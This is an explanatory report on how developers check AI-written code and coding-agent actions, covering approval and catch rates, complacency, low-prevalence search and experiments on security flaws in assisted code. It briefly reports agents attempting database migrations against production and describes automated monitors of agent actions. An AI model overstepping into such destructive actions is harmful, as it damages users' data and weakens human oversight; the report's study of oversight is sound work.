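# How carefully people review AI-written code and the actions of AI agents

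## Where people check AI code and agent actions, and how checking is measured

Software teams increasingly let AI systems write code, and they rely on people to check it. A coding assistant suggests code, usually a few lines at a time, and a person accepts, edits or rejects it. A coding agent carries out a whole programming task over many steps, editing files and running commands on the developer's machine. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

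AI-written code can contain bugs and security holes, and an agent can also do damage while it works, for instance by deleting data or exposing a password. Researchers have begun to study how many of these errors people stop, whether people check less carefully as the agents improve, and what makes them more careful again. The results are easy to misread because a developer may check less closely because there are fewer errors to find, or may check less closely than the risk warrants, and it can be hard for an observer to tell which.

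### One feature, four checks

Suppose a developer at a small online shop asks a coding agent to add a password reset, which emails customers who have forgotten their password a link to choose a new one. The *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, an organisation that publishes advice on web security, says this feature looks simple but often goes wrong. The link contains a token, a string of characters that stands in for the lost password, so anyone who has the token can take over the account. OWASP therefore recommends that tokens come from a cryptographically secure random generator, work only once and expire. The site should give the same reply whether or not an account exists, because otherwise an attacker can use the form to find out who the customers are. The site also shouldn't take the link's web address from the Host header, a field in the web request that the sender can forge.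 If it does, an attacker can request a reset for someone else's account and make the shop email that person a link that sends the token to the attacker's server when clicked.

A developer can stop an error at four points: the agent's plan, the suggested code, the commands and the finished change. Not every task includes all four.

Developers usually review the agent's plan first. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a mode in which the agent explores the code and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the source until the developer approves the plan. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a very similar mode for a rival agent. For the password reset, the plan might be six lines long, listing a new database table for tokens, two web pages, an email template, a mail library and some tests. The developer can then tell whether the agent has understood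 the request and chosen a sensible approach. But the plan can leave out almost everything on OWASP's list, because "generate a token" could mean either a safe token or a guessable one.

A plan is also only a forecast of the work, but several of the 17 experienced agent users interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) judged the finished work by how good the plan had looked. When developers approve a plan in Claude Code, they also choose how much checking follows. One option lets them approve each edit individually. Another starts the work in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the developer.

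The next chance to check comes when the AI proposes an edit. A coding assistant typically shows a few lines at the cursor, and the developer accepts them with a keystroke. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most edits. Suppose the new lines build the token by picking 32 characters with the programming language's ordinary random-number function. The output looks random, but an attacker who has seen enough of it can often predict the rest. The flaw is visible in the edit, but the developer has to know about this weakness to catch it. Omissions, such as a missing expiry check, are harder to spot because nothing on the screen shows where the missing code should be.

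To create the token table, the agent then has to run a database migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. This brings up a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. The developer sees the text of the command, which may look identical whether the settings behind it point to a test copy or to the shop's live customer database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempted migrations against a production database among the mistakes agents have made inside the company. Wu and colleagues treat approving actions as a separate check from reviewing code because a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the resulting code. Many commands no longer reach a person, because recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode by default.

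Finally, the agent bundles its edits into a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before merging it into the shared codebase. The reviewer may be a colleague or the developer who gave the agent the task. The pull request shows every added and deleted line, usually with a description and the results of automated tests. For the password reset, this might mean 400 lines in nine files, including the line that makes the token predictable, with every test passing. The pull request doesn't show the commands the agent ran or the surrounding code it left unchanged, such as the code that determines whether an intruder who is already logged in stays logged in after the reset. The tests can also miss flaws. If the agent tested that a fresh link works but not that a used link fails, the tests would pass even if the token were reusable. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed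 still checked test results instead of reading the code.

So each of the four checks can catch only some errors. A developer can catch the guessable token in the edit or in the pull request, but can catch the migration against the live database only at the command prompt. Careful review at the end doesn't undo an action the developer carelessly approved earlier.

People also review pull requests for reasons other than finding defects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, training newcomers, team awareness and governance. A colleague who has read the reset code can repair it when customers complain that the emails never arrive. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues approves every single line because, in meetings, other people make decisions that depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works.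 Another spent "quite a bit of time" on a change as small as a font size in agent-written code. A team that merges code unread loses this shared understanding and sense of ownership even if the code is flawless, and counting defects doesn't measure that loss.

### Approval rate, catch rate and false alarms

The approval rate is the share of prompts or reviews that end in approval, whether or not approval was right. It is the easiest measure to count, but the catch rate, the share of real defects or dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, is more useful. A defect that passes review is an escaped defect. Refusing something harmless is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer refuses.

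When Anthropic's engineers test an automated checker, they use the terms false-negative rate and false-positive rate. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that get through, or 100% minus the catch rate, and the false-positive rate is the false-alarm rate. Describing a reviewer takes both rates, because someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but gets no work done.

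An approval rate on its own reveals very little when danger is rare. Take 1,000 commands of which 10 are dangerous, and four imaginary reviewers:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Safe commands refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Careful but fallible | 9 of 10 | 5 of 990 | 98.6% | 90% |
| Refuses 1 in 100 at random, unread | 0.1 of 10 on average | 9.9 of 990 on average | 99.0% | 1% |
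| Approves everything unread | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 100% | 0% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who refuses at random have the same approval rate. In general, if *p* is the share of commands that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

If 1% of commands are harmful (*p* = 1%), catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. A slight change in how often people refuse harmless commands can have a larger effect on the rate.

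*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Users would reach that rate if 3 commands in 100 were dangerous and they refused exactly those. They would also reach it if 1 in 100 was dangerous and they approved it while refusing 3 harmless ones. The rate therefore doesn't show how many dangerous commands users catch. Anthropic grants that most of the prompts are probably safe, but still reads the figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex. Many may well do so, but that can't be established from the approval rate.

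A refusal doesn't always mean that the person caught a dangerous action. Many refusals may only mean that the person wanted the task done differently. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent works, 65% cited an agent that had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which items were bad. Researchers know this if they plant the defects themselves. Otherwise they have to wait for escaped defects to surface, and some never do. For example, a shop could run for years with guessable tokens before anyone tried guessing one, and until then its records would look the same as those of a shop without the flaw.

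### Complacency and calibrated trust

Even when reviewers become less careful and catch a smaller share of defects, fewer defects may escape. For example, if an agent produces 50 defective changes in every 1,000 and reviewers catch 80% of them, 10 escape. If a better agent produces only 10 defective changes in every 1,000, and reviewers skim and catch 40% of them, 6 escape. But if the team also merges three times as many changes in the same period, 18 defects escape, compared with 10 before.

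Whether the skimming was a mistake depends on how much harm the missed defects caused and how much effort it would have taken to find them. That comparison separates calibrated trust from complacency. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* defines trust calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can actually do. People who trust a system too much accept wrong output, and those who trust it too little reject good output. A reviewer with calibrated trust checks more closely when the system's actual error rate or the stakes are higher. A complacent reviewer checks less than the risk of error warrants because the system is usually right.

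Psychologists who study automation have disagreed about how to recognise complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that most definitions describe a person monitoring an automated system less often than some optimal or normal rate, with failures as a result. Some researchers infer complacency only when someone has missed an error. Merritt and colleagues consider this somewhat circular, since it defines the behaviour partly by its presumed outcome. It also misclassifies people, because an attentive reviewer can miss a subtle flaw and an inattentive one can go months without encountering one. The alternative is to compare how much people check with how much they ought to. Merritt and colleagues note that paying less attention to a highly reliable system may be rational, although it can delay or prevent the discovery of errors.

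This second definition is hard to apply to code review because there is no agreed figure for how much checking is enough. A weaker test is whether the same people check risky work more carefully than trivial work. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues give mixed evidence on this. Developers let agents work freely on throwaway prototypes and read closely when the code had to fit into an existing product, which is roughly what calibrated trust would look like. But some also deferred to the agent when they did not know the programming library. They checked less because they were less able to judge the code, even though it was no safer.

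### The kinds of evidence and their weak points

Experiments come closest to measuring a catch rate, because the researchers plant the errors and know the right answers. Their main weakness is the artificial setting. In Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, 1,053 paid testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated. They may have clicked faster than developers at work because they had nothing to lose, or more slowly because they felt watched, so it is hard to tell whether developers would check more or less carefully than the testers did.

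Usage logs from the companies that make coding agents cover real work on a very large scale. The logs record approvals, but they usually have no reliable label for whether the approved command was safe. The companies that hold the logs also sell the tools, so they have a commercial interest in the findings.

Public code repositories let outsiders count comments and approvals and measure the time before a merge, but they don't record when someone reads code without responding. The totals also depend on how researchers classify what they find. When a developer assigned work to an agent and then reviewed the result, Agarwal and colleagues could count that developer as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. This choice determined whether agent-written pull requests appeared to receive more or less independent review than human-written ones.

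Surveys and interviews can reveal habits and reasons that logs don't record, but they depend on what people notice and admit about themselves. Wu and colleagues caution that the frequencies they report are perceptions, not observed behaviour. Results also depend on who the respondents are. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicate, rushed or otherwise unusable, and 12 of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers.

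Older psychological research on how people monitor automation offers reasons why attention might slip. Much of it is about other work, such as flying aircraft, and it is uncertain how well it applies to reading code.

Incident reports describe real harm, sometimes with a minute-by-minute account of who approved what. They cover almost only failures, and the people who write them already know the outcome. They can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because a dangerous command that a developer refuses in time seldom leads to a report.

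## Theory: why scrutiny falls when errors become rare

The catch rate alone doesn't tell a team how many defects end up in its codebase, because that also depends on how many there were to catch. If *p* is the share of changes with a serious defect and *d* is the catch rate, then, as a share of all changes,

escaped defects = *p* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a serious defect and reviewers catch 80% of these. Defects then get past review in 2% of changes. The team switches to a better agent, which introduces serious defects in only 3% of its changes, but reviewers become less careful and catch only 20% of them. Defects now get past review in 2.4% of changes, slightly more than before, even though the new agent makes less than a third as many mistakes.

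Attention has to fall a long way for this to happen. With the better agent, reviewers need to catch only one defect in three to match the old result, in which defects escaped in 2% of changes. If an agent gets fewer than 2% of its changes wrong, fewer defects escape per change than before even if nobody reviews the changes. A team's results can therefore improve while its reviewers become careless, so the improvement doesn't show that they read enough.

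### How long a careful reviewer would read

A simple model can show how much reading is enough. The model and its numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has fitted them to real reviewers.

A reviewer reads a change for *e* hours, and each hour costs *w*. A defect that escapes costs *L*. The first minutes of reading find more than the last ones, so the catch rate rises quickly and then levels off:

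*d* = 1 − exp(−*ke*).

Here *k* measures how fast the reviewer finds defects. If *k* is 2 per hour, every 21 minutes of reading halves the chance that a defect remains unfound. The expected cost of a change is the cost of reading it plus the expected loss from a defect the reviewer misses:

*we* + *pL*·exp(−*ke*).

Reading on costs *w* per hour. It also reduces the expected loss, at a rate of *kpL*·exp(−*ke*) per hour, and this benefit shrinks as the reading goes on. The reviewer should stop when the benefit no longer exceeds the cost, which is when *w* = *kpL*·exp(−*ke*). Dividing both sides by *kL* gives

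*p*·exp(−*ke*) = *w*/(*kL*).

The left side is the share of changes in which a defect escapes. Because the right side doesn't contain *p*, a reviewer who correctly weighs reading time against expected losses lets defects through in the same share of changes whether the agent is good or bad. Only the reading time, *e* = ln(*kpL*/*w*)/*k*, changes. This holds until *p* falls to *w*/(*kL*). Below that point, even the first minute of reading is worth more than the expected loss it prevents.

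With *w* at $100, *L* at $10,000 and *k* at 2 per hour, the results are:

| Changes with a serious defect | Best reading time | Catch rate | Escaped defects, share of all changes | Reading cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 hours | 95% | 0.5% | $200 |
| 3% | 0.9 hours | 83% | 0.5% | $140 |
| 1% | 0.35 hours | 50% | 0.5% | $85 |
| 0.3% | none | 0% | 0.3% | $30 |

When the agent improves from 10% defective changes to 1%, the careful reviewer's catch rate drops from 95% to 50%. Reading less carefully is rational in this model, because spending 1.5 hours on each of the better agent's changes would bring the cost to about $155 per change, compared with $85 for the shorter reading. Merritt and colleagues allowed that it can be rational to pay less attention to a highly reliable system, but a researcher who saw only the catch rate might call this reviewer complacent.

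In the model, if the costs stay the same, a careful reviewer never lets the escaped share rise as the agent gets better. A rising escaped share may therefore be a better warning sign than a falling catch rate. In the first example, the escaped share rose from 2% to 2.4%, so those reviewers had cut back too far.

### When the reviewer gets it wrong

The calculation assumes that the reviewer bears the full loss from mistakes. Often the reviewer spends the time while customers or colleagues bear most of the loss. Suppose a reviewer bears only $1,000 of the $10,000. With the agent that gets 10% of changes wrong, the reviewer stops after 21 minutes, and defects escape in 5% of changes instead of 0.5%. Reading and losses together then cost $535 per change, compared with $200 for a reviewer who bears the full loss. With the agent that gets 1% wrong, the reviewer doesn't read at all, and the total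 is $100 compared with $85. So the conflict of interest does more damage when the agent is bad, although it is easier to see when the agent is good because the reviewer has stopped reading.

Reviewers also have to know *p*, and their evidence about it comes largely from their own reviews. A reviewer who believes that 1% of changes are defective when 10% are will stop after 21 minutes and miss half of a large number of defects.

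This mistake can reinforce itself. Suppose 1% of changes are defective and the reviewer starts out knowing this. The reviewer reads for 21 minutes, catches half the defects, and so finds defects in 0.5% of changes. If the reviewer takes 0.5% to be the agent's true error rate, the optimal reading time in the model falls to zero. A reviewer who then stops reading finds nothing, which seems to confirm that the agent is safe. With an agent that gets 10% of changes wrong, the same mistake does almost no harm, because the reviewer finds defects in 9.5% of changes and barely adjusts. Defects that surface later would correct the estimate, but some, such as a guessable password-reset token, might not surface for years.

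Errors also differ in severity, which a single value of *L* doesn't reflect. A better agent might stop making minor mistakes, such as a broken page layout, but keep making costly ones. If defective changes fall from 10% to 1% but the average loss rises from $10,000 to $100,000, the expected loss before review stays the same. The reviewer should then still read for 1.5 hours and catch 95% of defective changes, and a drop to 50% would be a serious failure.

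The remaining defects may also be harder to find. If *k* falls from 2 per hour to 1, reading the 1% agent's changes is no longer worth the time, so the reviewer stops and defects escape in 1% of changes instead of 0.5%. Stopping isn't complacency here either, because the reviewer has correctly judged that reading finds too little. The model leaves out the other benefits of reading, such as having a colleague who understands the reset code well enough to repair it.

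### Rare targets in visual search

The reviewer in the model decides to read less, but psychologists have found that even without such a decision, people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. They call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping grey photographs, a little like airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" give up sooner and sooner, until they spend less time on a display than it usually takes to find a target.

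Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses were mistaken key presses. They had 20 young adults search 1,400 displays for tools, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays contained one. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools, respectively. Those with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%, though before their corrections they had missed about as many as the other group. So people had often noticed the tool just after answering "absent".

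Fleck and Mitroff conclude that rarity doesn't raise the error rate when people can correct themselves. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because each group had only ten people and the condition where tools were rarest contained only 20 of them. The increase in the error rate from 4% to 10% could be real even though it wasn't statistically significant. They also mention a follow-up by Wolfe's group in which the miss rate remained fairly high even when people were penalised for answering too fast.

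A more recent experiment points to lapses of attention rather than slips of the hand. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

The best evidence on experts at work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough that cancers made up only about 1% of the workload. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in one sitting of about three hours and missed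 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six.

In the second setting the radiologists knew they were in a study, so the two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues expected motivation to be higher in the clinic, where real patients seemed to be at stake. But people may concentrate harder when they know someone is testing them, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

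Not every study finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices didn't miss lesions more often when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was easy. An earlier radiology experiment that Evans and colleagues discuss found that rarity didn't affect how well readers could tell diseased images from healthy ones, but a later analysis of the same data found that rarity did change how confident they were. This suggests that readers recognize disease just as well when it is rare but need more evidence before they report it.

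Demanding more evidence can be sensible when defects are rare. If a code reviewer becomes suspicious of 80% of defective changes and 5% of sound ones, 64% of the suspicions are correct when 10% of changes are defective, but only 14% are correct when 1% are. At the lower rate, a reviewer who acts on every suspicion will mostly hold up good work. Evans and colleagues think this response to rare events is probably adaptive in most of life, but perhaps not in medical screening, where a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm.

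The last column applies the identity from the start of this section, multiplying how often a target appeared by how often people missed it.

| Study | Displays or images with a target | Targets missed | Missed targets, share of all displays or images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50% | 7% | 3.5% |
| Wolfe and colleagues | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
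| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 1.9% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 2% | 31% | 0.6% |
| Evans and colleagues | 50% | 12% | 6.0% |
| Evans and colleagues | about 1% | 30% | about 0.3% |

In all three studies, people missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, but the total number of misses still fell steeply. If code reviewers behaved the same way, fewer defects per change would get past them as agents improved. For that number to rise instead, the share of defects they miss would have to increase much more than it did in these experiments.

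People also miss rare kinds of target among common ones, so the overall error rate may be the wrong thing to look at. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage, some much rarer than others. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer who regularly finds missing tests and confusing names might still overlook a rarer flaw, such as a guessable token.

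Under the model, such a reviewer should look hardest for the errors with the highest expected damage. People seem to do this only partly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for rare targets made people faster and more accurate at finding them. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

It is hard to know how much of this applies to code, but code reviewers also go through many items, most of them fine, and decide for themselves when to move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that medical screening images likewise stay in view until the expert moves on, unlike the brief signals in older research on vigilance.

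A tool in a photograph is visible to anyone who looks at the right spot, but a reviewer can look at the right line of code and still not notice a guessable token or a missing expiry check. Reviewers can also run the code, while people searching a photograph have no equivalent test.

Speed matters too. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took less than three seconds per display on average. Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 a day, so they doubted that hasty answers explain missed tumours.

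Permission prompts are closer to the laboratory task than pull requests are, because developers can answer one after another with a single key. Pressing the wrong key is also more dangerous at a prompt. A developer who approves a migration against the live database by mistake may have no time to take it back, whereas a reviewer can often withdraw a mistaken approval of a pull request before the merge.

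### Watching a machine that usually works

In research on complacency, people supervise a machine while doing something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures than those with alternating reliability.

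*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier technical report, describes an experiment of the same design in more detail. In it, 24 adults watched four gauges while an automated system dealt with some of the malfunctions. Of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes, the more reliable version of the system dealt with 14 and the less reliable version with nine. The researchers told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the system was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. People whose system varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of its failures, while the detection rate of those whose system stayed constant remained low. In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group improved, but still didn't catch up.

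The researchers had predicted this. They reasoned that people form a judgement of a machine when they first encounter it, and continue to question that judgement only if the machine's performance changes.

The 1992 experiment doesn't show that attention falls as machines become more reliable, although people sometimes cite it as proof. The effect it found depended on whether the system's reliability stayed constant. Among people whose system had constant reliability, it made no significant difference whether the system handled 14 of 16 malfunctions or only nine. Even the better version missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, so the experiment didn't test rare errors. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could also limit performance with automation that is at least 99% reliable, but they hadn't tested this. Later flight simulations did find that people monitored poorly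 when the automation was about as reliable as real equipment.

The effect depended on people having other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who only had to monitor the system noticed failures very well, whether or not its reliability was constant. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, also concluded that complacency arises when other work competes for a person's attention. It found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

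Their review also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice in place of one's own checking. People with this bias may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or follow its advice when it is wrong. For example, a reviewer might skip the token code because every automated test passed, or a developer might accept the agent's token function despite knowing of a safer one. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer may therefore help less than a team expects if both reviewers rely on the same passing tests.

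The flight simulation most resembles the situation of a developer who starts an agent in auto mode and turns to more pressing work. The agent asks for little, and nothing alerts the developer to a mistake. A permission prompt is different because it interrupts the developer and requires an answer, although it can't make the developer read the command. Reading a pull request with full attention is closer to the condition in which people did nothing but monitor. The researchers found no complacency in that condition, but reviewers may not always give a pull request that much attention.

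The simulation differs from code review in other ways too. Malfunctions disappeared from the gauges after ten seconds, while a pull request stays open for review. The participants had practised for ten minutes and had nothing at stake, whereas a developer may have years of experience and has to work with the code afterwards. Coding agents may also be less consistent than the constant system in the simulation, since they can do well on one task and badly on the next. This inconsistency might keep developers alert, but only if they notice the bad results.

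The drop after 20 minutes makes it plausible that people approving an agent's commands also catch fewer dangerous ones as a session goes on. But each participant spent only two hours with the system in total, so these experiments can't show whether reviewers grow less careful over months of working with the same agent.

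## Experiments on security flaws in code written with an assistant

In these experiments, researchers ask volunteers to write a program in which security matters, give some of them a coding assistant, and then look for flaws in the code. In one early experiment, people with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. In another, the assistant made little difference. In the newest experiments, most people wrote insecure code with or without an assistant.

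### Three explanations of a flaw

Suppose a developer uses an assistant to write a shop's password reset, and the code produces reset tokens that can be guessed. The assistant may have suggested the insecure random-number function, the developer may have missed the problem, or the developer might have used the same function without an assistant. All three can be true at once, because an assistant can suggest the same insecure line that the developer was about to type.

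Researchers who only compare people with and without an assistant measure the net result. With *p* as the share of suggestions that contain a particular flaw and *d* still the catch rate, the earlier formula for escaped defects needs only one more term: *h*, the share of people who would make the mistake unaided. If people take the relevant code from the assistant and don't add the flaw themselves, then

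change in the share of flawed programs = *p* × (1 − *d*) − *h*.

An experiment that finds people write equally secure code with and without an assistant doesn't show that they review its suggestions carefully. For example, if 20% of people would make a certain mistake on their own, the assistant makes no difference when 40% of its suggestions contain that mistake and people catch half of them. It also makes no difference when 20% of its suggestions contain the mistake and nobody catches any.

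Researchers need more than a comparison between two groups to tell these cases apart. They can record every suggestion to see which flaws the model wrote and which of those people removed. They can also plant flawed suggestions to see how often people accept them. A group without an assistant shows how often people would have made the same mistakes anyway, but only on average, because the same person can't write a program for the first time both with and without an assistant.

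### Two early experiments that disagree

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, about two thirds of them undergraduates, up to two hours for a series of short programming tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use a version of OpenAI's Codex in a separate window, where they could enter requests and copy the answers. The other 14 had no assistant. Everyone could search the web. The researchers graded the answers to five tasks, and the table shows the share of people whose answer they judged fully secure.

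| Task | Language | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text | C | 21% | 14% |

Over all five tasks, that makes about 19% of the assisted answers secure and 31% of the unassisted ones.

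On the encryption task, people with the assistant more often used trivial ciphers, such as swapping each letter for another. On the signing task, the usual flaw was a poor source of randomness, which came with the library the assistant had chosen. One participant received code that lacked an import statement, used the error messages to work out which library to import, checked that the signing ran correctly and submitted the insecure code.

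In the folder task, the assistant's code often had a similar flaw. It checked only that a file's path began with the folder's name, although such a path can still lead out of the folder. People who avoided this mistake tended to know about it already or to learn about it from a web search. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched less.

Code written for the database task can be vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the program runs it. Perry and colleagues report that 36% of participants with an assistant wrote code with this flaw, compared with 7% of those without one. But their table of results gives the second figure as 21%, and at 21% the difference is not statistically significant.

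The overall result is uncertain too, because only 14 people worked without the assistant. Perry and colleagues estimated the effect across all tasks, adjusting for participants' security classes, student status and programming experience. People with the assistant had roughly half the odds of giving a secure answer. The plausible range runs from about a quarter of the odds to no difference, so the result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

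In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C, where programmers manage memory themselves and a small mistake can let an attacker overwrite data. Half of the students saw suggestions from a less powerful Codex model as they typed. Three of the researchers then read all the programs together, without knowing which students had been given the assistant.

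The students with the assistant produced severe security flaws at a rate at most 10% higher, in relative terms, than the other students did. Sandoval and colleagues chose the 10% margin because medical trials often use it to decide whether a side effect is tolerable, and they concede that the choice is subjective. Their result rules out a large increase in flaws, but a small one is still possible.

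The researchers also recorded which suggestions the students accepted. In the assisted group, 63% of the flaws were in code the students had written themselves and 36% were in accepted suggestions. For example, one second-year student submitted a suggested function unchanged. It passed the basic tests, but it copied an item's name into a fixed-size space without checking the length, so a long name would overwrite whatever came next in memory. The assistant didn't necessarily cause 36% of the flaws, though, because the students might have made the same mistakes if they had written those functions themselves.

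Several differences between the two experiments could explain why they disagree:

- **Tasks.** Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on a piece of specialist knowledge, such as which library is safe, and the assistant often got it wrong. Many flaws in the shopping list were ordinary slips in handling memory, which students make often with or without help. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, warns that such a high baseline can hide a difference between the groups, and that the answer could flip for web software.
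- **Language.** Perry and colleagues' one C task didn't show clear harm either. But their assistant often answered it in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly. The task therefore says little about what people do with C code that looks usable.
- **What counted as a flaw.** Perry and colleagues graded each answer as a whole, so a single serious mistake could make it insecure. Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line and per function. An assistant that added one serious mistake to an otherwise clean program would change the first measure much more than the second.
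- **Working conditions.** Two hours for several unrelated problems leaves less time for checking than two weeks for one program.

Both samples were small, so chance may also explain part of the gap, and most participants were students. Both Codex models are long superseded, so the flaw rates shouldn't be applied to current assistants.

### Larger and newer experiments

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with Google's Gemini. The researchers hired 159 developers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and asked them to build a small website where users register, log in and keep a list of links. A third of the developers used no AI, a third used the free version of Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security and checked the 138 working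 submissions for five common flaws.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords stored insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Visitors can plant code in a page (cross-site scripting) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Other sites can trigger actions in a user's name (request forgery) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Input not properly checked | 83% | 90% | 78% |

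On average, developers avoided 1.8 of the five flaws without AI, 2.1 with the free version of Gemini and 2.3 with the paid one. These differences weren't statistically significant, but the sample was only large enough to reliably detect medium-sized or larger effects. If Gemini had any effect, it probably made the code slightly more secure, which is the opposite of what Perry and colleagues found.

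The individual flaws are more informative than the average. Nearly everyone left the site open to request forgery, so most of the developers who used Gemini would probably have done so without it. Gemini seems to have helped with password storage, which 40% of developers got wrong without AI and about 19% got wrong with it. But the experiment can't show whether developers checked Gemini's code, because Jost and colleagues collected only the finished code, not the prompts and suggestions. Gemini might have suggested insecure storage 19% of the time with nobody noticing, or 38% of the time with developers catching half the cases.

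An earlier experiment by Asare and colleagues, which Jost and colleagues summarise, also found some benefit. The 25 participants, who were students and professionals, wrote more secure C code for the more complex of two problems when they used GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. Copilot made no difference to security on the easier problem.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave two harder tasks to professionals, 44 freelance developers with at least a year of Java experience. Both tasks relied on ready-made security functions. One was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account through OAuth, which lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running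 on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The researchers varied the order and told the developers beforehand that they would judge the code's security.

Everyone completed the connection task, taking 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without it. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, all 44 developers left out a check that the server's certificate belongs to the intended server. Without this check, an attacker holding a certificate for another site can intercept the connection. Of the 22 developers with Copilot, 18 allowed outdated encryption standards, as did 19 of the 22 without it. One developer with Copilot and two without made the program accept any certificate.

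The Gmail programs had a similar pattern. None of those the researchers analysed included a value that ties Google's reply to the right user's session, or used PKCE, a safeguard that confirms that the program finishing the login is the one that started it. Two developers without Copilot also sent login data unencrypted, which nobody with Copilot did.

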